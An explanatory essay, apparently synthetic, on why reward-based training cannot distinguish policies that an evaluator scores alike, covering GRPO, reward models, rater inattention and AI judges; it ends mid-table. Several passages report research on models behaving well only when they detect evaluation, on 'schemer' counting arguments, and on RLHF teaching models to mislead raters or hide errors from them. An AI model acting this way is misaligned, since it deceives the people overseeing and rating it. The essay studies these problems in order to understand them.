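# Why training cannot choose among policies that its evaluator scores identically

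## What does it mean for an evaluator to score two policies identically?

Developers usually build a modern language model in two stages. First, they train a neural network to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Then they train it further to make it usable, and much of this training relies on scores. The model produces an answer, an evaluator scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores stand in for human preferences.

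If two ways of behaving earn the same score, training cannot use the score to choose between them, even if people care a lot about the difference. In AI alignment, the worrying case is when one model reports what it knows and the other says whatever its rater will believe. Before discussing that case, we should define "a way of behaving" and "the same score."

### Policies and scored training

A policy is the rule by which a model turns inputs into outputs. Lambert (2026) gives the example of a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its input is the room temperature, its output is to turn the heater on or off, and one possible policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. This policy also covers temperatures the room never reached while the thermostat was learning, just as a language model's policy covers prompts that did not appear in training.

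A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The network first computes a raw number for each option. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to one. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the raw numbers. A difference of 0 gives each option 50%, and a difference of 2 gives the option with the higher number about 88%.

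A round of scored training begins with a batch of prompts from a dataset. The policy generates one or more answers to each prompt, an evaluator scores them, and an optimiser changes the network's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the altered policy, and a training run may go through thousands or millions of batches. The training distribution is the range of inputs on which the policy runs and receives scores. The starting model is the model before the first round, with the probabilities it already gives to each behaviour.

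Most developers also add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight relative to the score, so a higher coefficient keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint of its type as of 2026. Because the penalty does not depend on whether an answer is good, "score" here means only the evaluator's grade.

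### What does the scoring

The evaluator is whatever produces the training score. It can be a person who rates outputs from 1 to 5 or picks the better of two. But human judgement is slow and expensive. Lambert puts a single human comparison at about a dollar or more in 2026, and training needs a great many scores.

Developers therefore often collect a limited set of human comparisons and train a reward model on them, that is, a model that predicts which outputs people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the difference between two numbers yields a predicted preference:

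P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is again softmax for two options. When the scores are equal, the prediction is that people would split evenly between the options, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

An AI judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to grade another model's outputs. Each judgement costs less than a cent. For some tasks, an automatic check, such as a set of tests that code must pass, is enough.

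These evaluators differ in how finely they grade, and so in how often they produce exact ties. A pass-or-fail check gives every passing answer the same score. A five-point rating sorts all possible answers into five bins. Some comparison forms let the rater declare a tie, as does one influential prompt for AI judges. Other forms use a scale with an even number of points, so raters who see no difference must still pick a side, and their picks will tend to cancel out. A reward model's score can have many decimal places, so two different answers will seldom get exactly the same score, and its ties are mostly approximate.

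### Three kinds of tie

The score of a policy is its average grade over training inputs and sampled outputs:

J(policy) = E[score(input, output)]

E is the average over inputs drawn from the training distribution and over the policy's outputs for those inputs. In practice, developers estimate this average from a batch, so two policies with the same J can still get slightly different estimates in any one batch.

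An equal-score class is a set of policies that all get the same J from a given evaluator on given training inputs. Policies can be in the same class for different reasons. In the invented example below, a rater grades answers from 0 to 10. The first three prompts are in training and equally common. The fourth is not in training, and its row shows the grades the rater would give if asked.

| Prompt | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
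|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 15% of 80? | "12": 8 | "12": 8 | "It comes to 12": 8 | "12, as 10% is 8 and 5% is 4": 9 |
| Why is the sky blue? | "Air scatters blue light most": 6 | "Air scatters blue light most": 6 | "Blue light bounces off the air": 6 | "It reflects the sea": 3 |
| Name my grey cat | "Ash": 7 | "Ash": 7 | "Smoke": 7 | "Earl Grey": 9 |
| What is 15% of 90? (not in training) | "13.5": 8 | "12": 0 | "It comes to 13.5": 8 | "13.5, as 10% is 9 and 5% is 4.5": 9 |
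| Average, training prompts | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average, all four prompts | 7.25 | 5.25 | 7.25 | 7.5 |

Policies A and B give identical answers to every training prompt but differ on some other prompts. A calculates percentages, while B answers "12" to any question about 15%. This is an unseen-input tie, and no evaluator can distinguish the policies on the training prompts, because their answers there are the same.

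Policies A and C give different answers, but the rater gives them the same grade on each prompt. In this same-grade tie, the difference is visible in the answers, but the rater either misses it or gives it no weight. Mixtures also belong to the class, since a policy that suggests "Ash" 60% of the time and "Smoke" the rest still averages 7, as does any other split.

Policies A and D get different grades on every prompt, but their average grades are the same. D gets the sky wrong and makes up for it with a fuller answer to the sum and a funnier one about the cat. This kind of tie is easier for training to break than the others, because the grades on individual prompts still differ. A policy that copied A on the sky and D on the other two prompts would average 8, and training can move towards it from either A or D. By contrast, every mixture of A, B and C scores 7 on the training prompts.

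### Cases outside the table

The standard examples of an unseen-input tie come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end required the same moves. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study a similar case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), with a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. They call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every best route to the corner is also a best way of getting the cheese. Training in such a maze never penalizes a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly.

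*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives several everyday examples of different policies receiving the same score. In one, two coding agents fix a bug, and the evaluator checks only whether the code passes the tests provided. One agent adds special cases for the inputs that had failed, while the other repairs the underlying fault, and both score 1. In another, one customer service agent talks a complaint through and a second immediately gives a full refund, and both customers tick "satisfied". The paper also cites earlier work on simulated robots, in which a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on the usual score. Such jerky control can damage a physical machine, but the score did not account for this.

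Averaging ties are familiar from benchmarks, where a single accuracy figure can hide a model's systematic failure at one particular skill.

### A tie holds only for a given evaluator and given inputs

Cherep and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identification. A measure M does not identify a property people care about, such as robustness, if two policies can get the same score on M but differ in that property. Telling the two apart requires a further test on which their results differ. Whether such a test exists depends on what the testers can observe and which situations they can set up.

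The table shows that different ties need different fixes. Adding the fourth prompt separates A from B, and also from D, but A and C still tie at 7.25. Separating A from C requires a different evaluator, such as a physicist who objects to "bounces off". The tie between A and D, which comes from averaging, would break even without a new prompt if the question about the sky came up twice as often as each of the others. A would then average 6.75 and D would average 6.

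*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level during training. This added variety was enough for the resulting agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

Training may not be able to choose between two policies if they score differently on only a few inputs. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and is otherwise perfect, then falls at most 0.001 short of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version: if the share of training situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than the optimiser's margin of error, then some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal. In practice, a near tie this small behaves like a tie. They propose searching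 for the mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result and training on those. This requires a trustworthy score in those mazes, which they explicitly assume.

More of the usual tests can also fail to distinguish policies, because a policy may react to signs that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats two hypotheses about a model as equivalent under an evaluation if they lead to the same distribution of observable results, even if they differ elsewhere. Good behaviour in the evaluation then shows only that the model belongs to a class of policies that behave well there. Santos-Grueiro showed that such a class can include unwelcome policies by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation and to act differently when it did not. Extra tests with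 the same signs would still score this model the same as one that always complies.

### What is left to decide

Training produces a policy even when many others would have scored equally well, a situation machine-learning researchers call underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that this is common in deep learning, where the same training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out test data but behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that the more underspecified the problem is, the more the outcome depends on arbitrary choices and chance.

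A counting argument in *Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, shows how many rules can fit the same training examples. If a rule gives a yes-or-no answer based on three yes-or-no facts, there are 8 possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Five distinct examples settle five of the answers and leave three open, so 8 rules fit the examples perfectly. On each remaining input, half of these rules answer yes and half answer no. With *m* facts and *n* distinct examples, 2^(2^m − n) rules fit, a number that quickly becomes enormous as *m* grows. If all rules were equally likely to be true, no method of choosing among them would do better than any other on new inputs.

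Learning works because the world is not like that, and because learning methods have inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything in a method that makes it favor one solution over another that fits the training signal equally well. The most common is a preference for the simplest rule that fits, although what counts as simple depends on the language used to write the rules. Reinforcement learning appears to have another bias. Lambert reports experiments in which a new task had many high-scoring solutions, and reinforcement learning tended to settle on ones whose output probabilities were close to the starting model's, even without an explicit KL penalty.

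## Why can the score not break the tie?

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The evaluator affects training only through the scores it gives to outputs on training inputs.
2. Policies A and B get the same scores on those inputs.
3. A rule that chooses between policies by their scores alone must treat policies with the same scores alike.
4. Therefore, if training ends with A rather than B, something other than the evaluator's scores made the difference.

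"The same scores" has to mean the same grades prompt by prompt, which leaves out ties that come only from averaging.

Almost by definition, the evaluator works only through its scores, but developers have other information. They talk to the model, run tests that were not part of training, and sometimes examine its internals before deciding whether to release it or train it again. Each of these checks is in effect another evaluator, and the argument covers only the training score.

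The premise about rules that use only scores needs a proof.

### The symmetry proof

Suppose a selection rule takes a list of named policies with their scores and returns the probability of choosing each policy. The rule uses only the scores if renaming the policies never changes any policy's probability.

Swapping the names A and B in the list A: 7, B: 7, C: 5 leaves the list unchanged, so the rule must give each name the same probability as before. But the policy now called A used to be called B, and it has kept its old probability. A and B must therefore have had equal probabilities before the swap.

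Let s be the list of scores, s′ the same list with the scores of A and B swapped, and p(A; s) the probability that the rule chooses A given s.

p(A; s′) = p(B; s), because names make no difference

p(A; s′) = p(A; s), because equal scores make s′ and s the same list

So p(A; s) = p(B; s). If the rule returns a set of winners instead of probabilities, the same steps show that the set contains both policies or neither.

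A rule that breaks the tie is easy to write, but it has to use something other than the score. Choosing the top-scoring policy whose name comes first in the alphabet uses names, and choosing the shorter one uses length. A coin toss gives both policies an equal chance, and the result of the toss decides between them.

### Equal scores in real update rules

Real training never has a list of complete policies to choose from. It samples answers and adjusts one network. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, the policy produces a group of answers to one prompt and the evaluator scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

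advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers all score 7, the average is 7 and each answer's difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero, and standard GRPO sets the advantages to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the score-driven part of the objective then has zero gradient. Every term in that part is multiplied by an advantage, so it equals zero whatever the network's parameters are. Only a KL penalty, if the developers use one, still moves the policy.

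*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the length of the update scales with the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half the answers are right and 0 if all or none are.

Engineers mostly regard such groups as a waste of computing power. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers grows during training, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch. It discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Other methods try to learn from the tied groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including one that builds advantages from the policy's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about each next word. That method updates the policy even when the scores are equal, but the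 differences between its advantages come from the entropy.

Near ties behave similarly, and in other algorithms too. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the expected gradient for a single input:

size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of scores)^(2/3)

L is the length of the output, and γ measures how strongly the network's raw numbers respond to a change in its parameters. When the spread of scores shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the limit shrinks by a factor of 100. A similar result holds for proximal policy optimisation, another widely used algorithm, at the start of each round. The result is the same whether the tied answers are good or bad.

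The problem also appeared in practice, in three of the seven text-generation datasets in a benchmark. For many inputs in those three, the pretrained model's answers all got nearly the same mediocre score, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem, but training the model on example answers first worked much better. For some datasets, examples for 1% of the inputs were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them. The examples supplied information missing from the scores on the model's own answers.

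### When the raters are split

A tie between human raters also tends to carry over to a reward model. Suppose raters compare two answers many times and prefer each one half the time. Let d be the difference between the rewards that the model gives to the two answers. The usual training loss for this pair is

loss = ½ ln(1 + e^−d) + ½ ln(1 + e^d)

The loss is about 1.13 at d = 2 and reaches its minimum of about 0.69 at d = 0. Its slope is the predicted preference for answer 1 minus one half. So whichever answer the reward model rates higher, gradient descent narrows the gap between the two rewards until they are equal.

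With a limited number of comparisons, the two scores will rarely match exactly. If 53 out of 100 raters choose answer 1, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(53/47), or about 0.12. Other comparisons can also create a gap, because the reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer. Training on this reward model then pushes the policy slightly towards one answer, even though the raters as a group had no preference. The premise of equal scores doesn't hold in this case, because the evaluator used in training is the reward model, and it scores the two answers differently.

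### Mitchell and the no-free-lunch theorems

*No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website about these results, traces the idea behind the argument to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739–40 that experience gives us no reason to draw conclusions about objects we have not experienced.

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that training examples alone never single out one hypothesis among those that fit them. If a learner allows every possible yes-or-no rule and prefers none, the rules that fit split evenly on any new input, so even a vote among them ends in a tie, and the learner needs a bias to classify that input.

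*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) extended the point from single hypotheses to whole learning methods. Wolpert measured error only on inputs outside the training set and showed that, loosely speaking, any two methods each outperform the other in equally many possible worlds. For example, if the methods disagree on one unseen yes-or-no question, then for every possible world in which "yes" is correct, there is another that differs only in that "no" is correct.

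The result holds even for methods that seem absurd. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose a learning algorithm, tests each candidate on data held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" does the same test but keeps the one with the most errors. Averaged evenly over all possible truths, the two methods do equally well on new inputs.

These theorems concern ties between policies that differ only on unseen inputs. They are less relevant to ties that arise because the rater gives different outputs the same grade. They also don't show that a learning method's biases hurt its performance in the real world, because the real world has patterns.

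### The same problem in testing

In February 2026 Santos-Grueiro proved a counterpart for people who test a finished model. The theorem concerns hypotheses about a model that are equivalent under an evaluation, which the paper calls "normative indistinguishability". It rests on three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible hypotheses include some under which the model's behaviour depends on signs that a test is under way.
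- At least two hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions and differ on others.

Therefore, no behavioural test limited to those interactions can distinguish these two hypotheses better than guessing. The probability of a given transcript is the probability of the evaluator's messages times the probability of the model's replies. Both factors are the same under either hypothesis, so every transcript is equally likely under both.

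Most of the conclusion comes from the last assumption, which posits two hypotheses that agree in the tests and differ outside them. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional rather than a universal impossibility, and acknowledges that inductive biases or other constraints could determine how a model behaves outside the tests. The theorem therefore does not establish how likely the unwelcome hypothesis is.

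An invented example in the paper shows how the assumptions could hold. An agent has to cross a grid with deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One possible agent takes the safe path where there are many guardrails and a risky shortcut where there are few, so in the tests it behaves just like a careful agent.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can diverge:

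V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any set of actions, and I is how much information the model's inputs carry about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.005 nats, V is at most 0.1, so no kind of action can be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. This limit is reassuring only if test inputs closely resemble real ones, which they often don't.

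### Arbitrary does not mean random

The main objection to the argument is that gradient descent uses more than scores. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) separates a GRPO update into the advantages, which come from the scores, and, for each sampled answer, the direction in which moving the parameters would make that answer more likely. These directions depend on the network's current parameters and on which answers it happened to produce.

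The symmetry proof therefore applies only partly to a real network. Repeating it there would require swapping the parts of the network that produce A and B, as well as their names. A network already trained on a huge body of text will hardly ever be symmetrical between two behaviors.

Suppose a starting model behaves like A 90% of the time and like B 10% of the time, and the two always get the same score. A rule that used only scores would give each 50%. GRPO without a KL penalty makes no update and leaves the split at 90 to 10. The scores did not produce this split, so the argument's conclusion still holds, but training is not equally likely to end up with either policy.

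The outcome is arbitrary with respect to the evaluator, because nothing in the scores favours A, but it need not be random. When two runners finish in a dead heat and the organiser lists them alphabetically, the order doesn't reflect their speed, but anyone who knows their names can predict it. Similarly, the CoinRun agents generally ran to the end of the level rather than splitting evenly between the end and the coin.

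This distinction affects how much we can learn from counting policies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a counting argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain influence later. Many different long-term goals would lead a system to scheme, so there are far more possible schemers than systems that simply want a high reward. If training picked at random from everything that scores well, it would probably pick a schemer. A reader objected in the comments that counting arguments are invalid without an account of which solutions neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound, because a thousand policies that the network almost never learns can matter less than one that it learns easily.

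### Is inductive bias only a tie-breaker?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes the view that reward first narrows the set of possible policies and inductive bias then determines which of the remaining ones training produces. He cites an experiment in which a simulated mouse was trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares, so running to the corner was often not enough to get it. If reward really narrowed the set first, Turner argues, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

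*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) found that the trained network pursued several goals depending on the context. The group's online write-up of the same name reports that the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. A statistical model with four distance measures correctly predicted its choice in 83.3% of mazes held out for testing. The strongest factor was how close the cheese was to the top-right corner.

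This is good evidence against the idea that training finds one simple goal that earns the full reward by itself, but weaker evidence against the argument about ties. When the group trained a fresh copy of the network, the copy learned to reach the cheese in almost every training maze. Its overall policy therefore scored about as well in training as one that always goes to the cheese, and the two would differ mainly in mazes not used in training.

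Turner also argues, without relying on mazes, that trained agents often fail to maximise reward even in training, because an update can only reinforce what the agent has done. If a precise sequence of 300 actions in the video game StarCraft triggered a glitch worth a million points, an agent that never stumbled on the sequence would never learn it, however high the reward. Bias can therefore favour a lower-scoring policy over a top-scoring one, as well as break ties.

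Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, had already replied to a broader version of Turner's view in 2022. He agreed that gradient descent does not find the best possible policy, but argued that if model A gets a lower loss than model B, this is a strong reason, though not a proof, to expect gradient descent to learn A. He also expected that a system that understands the world well would tend to perform better by choosing actions for the reward they will bring than by trying to complete the task, unless developers took extraordinary care to make the reward signal perfect. Turner answered that this argument explains why an outcome ought to happen but does not trace the steps that would cause it. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their aim.

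Christiano's point does not apply when two policies are exactly tied, because neither has the lower loss. It still matters because a tie may not last. If a rater makes mistakes on a few training prompts, the policy that exploits those mistakes gets a slightly higher score, and training then favors that policy.

*Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads* proposes a test of the two views. Anyone who expects a powerful model not to pursue reward is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent falls short, so they should be able to predict such shortfalls repeatedly and in advance. The maze study is a small start, with mixed results. The researchers correctly predicted that the mouse would be less drawn to cheese that was farther away in a straight line, even after controlling for path length. They also predicted that a mouse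 farther from the corner would be less likely to choose the cheese, but their full statistical model showed the opposite.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes a position between the two. It treats success in training as a crucial but not overriding factor, and compares the outcome to Bayesian inference, which combines prior odds with evidence. Suppose the odds favour A over B by 9 to 1 before training. A tie in the scores leaves them at 9 to 1. If B scores somewhat better, and this counts as 3 to 1 evidence for B, A is still ahead by 3 to 1. Evidence of 90 to 1 would put B ahead by 10 to 1. On this view, a bias settles exact ties and can also outweigh a modest difference in score. This probably happens in current language models, many of which seem to finish reinforcement learning without learning certain cheats that would have raised their scores, because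 they never tried them during training.

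## Which differences do reward models, human raters and AI judges miss?

In a same-grade tie, the policies give different answers but earn the same grade because the evaluator misses the differences. A more discerning evaluator can break the tie. The differences that human raters miss matter most, because developers train reward models on human choices and often test AI judges against them.

### Human raters

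If raters who compare two answers split about evenly, the answers may be equally good. Or one may be much worse in a way that takes an hour to check, and nobody spent the hour. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes both situations with one equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = default + attention × true difference

Here *p* is the probability that a rater picks answer 1. The true difference is how much better answer 1 would seem to a rater who had noticed everything relevant. Attention is a nonnegative number that sets how strongly this difference affects the choice. The default covers anything that sways the choice regardless of quality, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left.

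Suppose the default is zero. With a true difference of 0.2 and attention of 1, raters pick the better answer 55% of the time. With a true difference of 4 and attention of 0.05, the product is again 0.2, so the rate is still 55%. With attention of 1, they would have picked the better answer 98% of the time. A standard reward model has no term for attention, so it learns a gap of 0.2 from both sets of choices, even though the true difference in the second is 4.

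The equation draws on rational inattention, an economic theory of how people choose when information takes effort to gather. Xing treats the equation as a simplification motivated by the theory, because the exact derivation holds only under narrower conditions.

Collecting more labels is an expensive remedy. Even if the default is zero and the attention is known, working out which answer is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least

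3.24 / (attention × true difference)²

independent labels. For a true difference of 4, that is 81 labels at attention of 0.05 and 8,100 at attention of 0.005. At zero attention no number of labels is enough.

In practice, nobody knows the raters' attention or defaults. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the raters' choices exactly. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot recover the true differences without further assumptions.

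Uneven attention can even reverse the ranking. The example below adds numbers to one of Xing's. Answer A is truly better than B, B is better than C, and the majority is right about every pair.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the reward model that best fits these choices gives A a reward of about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. B's advantage over C is easy to see, so B beats C by a wide margin, which outweighs its narrow loss to A. Training on this reward model would push a policy towards B.

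Xing looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single quality score for each model explained the votes, model A's lead over model B plus B's lead over model C would equal A's lead over C, measured in log-odds. Across 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. Uneven attention would have this effect, but so could pooling votes from different people on different prompts, as Xing acknowledges. The departures are also small, so they give only modest support to the uneven-attention model.

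A second dataset comes closer to measuring attention. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, and the experimenters knew the right answer. The effect of a given difference on people's choices varied sixfold from person to person. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that companies collecting comparisons should record response times. These may help less with hidden flaws in AI outputs, because the participants could see everything they needed on the screen, while a rater who doesn't suspect a flaw can choose the wrong answer quickly.

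Raters sometimes miss a difference because they never see the evidence for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that runs into an error while installing software. One version of the agent leaves the error message in the log and another hides it. A rater who sees only the log prefers the second version, although the installation failed both times. Lang and colleagues proved that when raters judge by what they believe happened, training on their feedback can produce policies that appear to perform better than they do, or that spend more effort than is worthwhile on making good work visible. Even if developers know exactly what the raters could see and correct for it, the feedback can still fit several different reward functions.

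In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts or its solutions to programming problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programming problems. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but time limits are normal in paid rating work. The experiment shows that when raters score some wrong answers the same as correct ones, training can make those missed errors more common.

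### AI judges

AI judges read faster than people and are far cheaper, but they have judged poorly on at least one open-ended task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, such as a question about why a safety benchmark fails to predict real attacks. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

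The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human accuracy. Baig and colleagues found that the models got between about 41% and 60% right, where guessing would get 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most. Every other model's score was close enough to 50% that guessing could explain it.

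The order of the proposals was part of the problem, since swapping them changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Developers can average over both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, but if a judge's probabilities depend only on the order, averaging produces a tie. For example, if a judge gives a proposal a 62% chance of being better when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, the average is 50%.

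The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, even though they received the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on this. When both proposals came from the same prompt, the models' written justifications suggested that the prompt drove 42% of their predictions. Removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Training a policy with such a judge would reward proposals that echo the prompt and give little reward for choosing an important problem.

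It is hard to say how much of this is the judges' fault, because the researchers often disagreed too. Before discussion, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% figure comes from pairs that passed a strict filter, so it is weak evidence of how well people judge research proposals in general.

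Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed research problems and let them design experiments one after another, while a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the level of the best human expert with less than half the computing power. TASTE offers no such feedback. A judge that has to predict whether an idea will work may miss differences that a single experiment would reveal.

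What an AI judge misses also depends on its instructions. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a judge's rubric could leave its benchmark results intact but lower its accuracy on other data, by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Policies trained on the judge's verdicts learned its shifted preferences. Two rubrics can therefore score the same on the developers' checks and still reward different behaviour.

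### Reward models

A reward model reproduces its raters' oversights and habits. Suppose answer 1 is better than answer 2 by 3 points, but raters' attention to the difference is only 0.1, so only 0.3 points affect their choices. Suppose they also like answer 2's format, which adds 0.5 points in its favour. They will then favour answer 2 by 0.2 points. If they consistently like that format, the reward model can fit their choices perfectly, and the fit will not show that part of the reward reflects only format.

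Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it picks the preferred answer in a fixed set of comparisons. Earlier studies found that accuracy can be a poor guide to how good a policy the reward model will train. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) examined this question for generative reward models, which are both reward models and AI judges because they are language models trained to compare two answers and write a verdict.

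For a creative writing task, the team first trained a large reference judge on Reddit votes for pairs of stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges. "Answer-only" judges output just a verdict, while "thinking" judges write out their reasoning first. They used each smaller judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. The judge compared the stories in both orders, and if its two verdicts cancelled out, the training code dropped the pair, so the policy learned nothing from it.

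Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size on the fixed comparisons. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. Similarly, a checkpoint of one thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

A policy can get worse during training even when its judge's measured accuracy is high. In one run, training raised a thinking judge's accuracy from about 60% to 83%. The policy trained with that judge peaked at 803 on a chess-style rating scale but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the original judge was at 542.

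Accuracy on a fixed set, in this case of stories that people wrote, measures how often a judge errs on that set but not whether its errors have something in common. Suppose two judges each get 10 comparisons in 100 wrong, one at random and the other always in favour of stories with a twist ending. Their accuracy is the same, but a policy can learn to score higher with the second judge by adding a twist to every story, and its stories will then look less and less like the ones in the accuracy test. Raychev and colleagues consider a shift of this kind a plausible explanation of their results but did not measure it.

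In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from an answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line. The judge only compared pairs of stories written for the same prompt, so it could not detect this repetition across prompts. A policy with varied openings could have earned the same verdicts.

The study's evidence about which judges are better is seriously limited, because the reference judge is itself an answer-only model from the same family as the small judges and may share their preferences. A different, larger model compared stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to even. The study is therefore stronger evidence for a gap between judges' accuracy and their usefulness in training than for answer-only judges producing better stories.

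### What a better evaluator buys

Better evaluators help because they distinguish policies that weaker ones score alike or nearly alike, so the choice among those policies depends less on inductive bias. In the same experiments, a policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 points under an answer-only judge of its own size, 1,549 under one twice as large and 1,719 under one with 14 billion parameters. For human raters, Xing's bound implies that doubling their attention cuts the minimum number of labels to a quarter.

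Another approach is to combine several evaluators, so that two policies remain tied only if each evaluator scores them identically. How much this helps depends on whether the evaluators miss the same differences.

Suppose an assistant runs checks on some data and writes a report. It may ramble, misquote figures or conceal a failed check. Each combination of these faults, including none, is a different policy, so there are eight. Each evaluator gives a report 1 point unless it detects a fault. The human rater detects only rambling, and the AI judge detects only misquoted figures. Reward model X, trained on scores from people who could read the assistant's full log, detects only concealment. Reward model Y, trained on scores from ordinary raters, detects only rambling, as they do.

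| Policy's faults | Human rater | AI judge | Model X | Total with X | Model Y | Total with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rambles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Misquotes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Conceals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rambles, misquotes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rambles, conceals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
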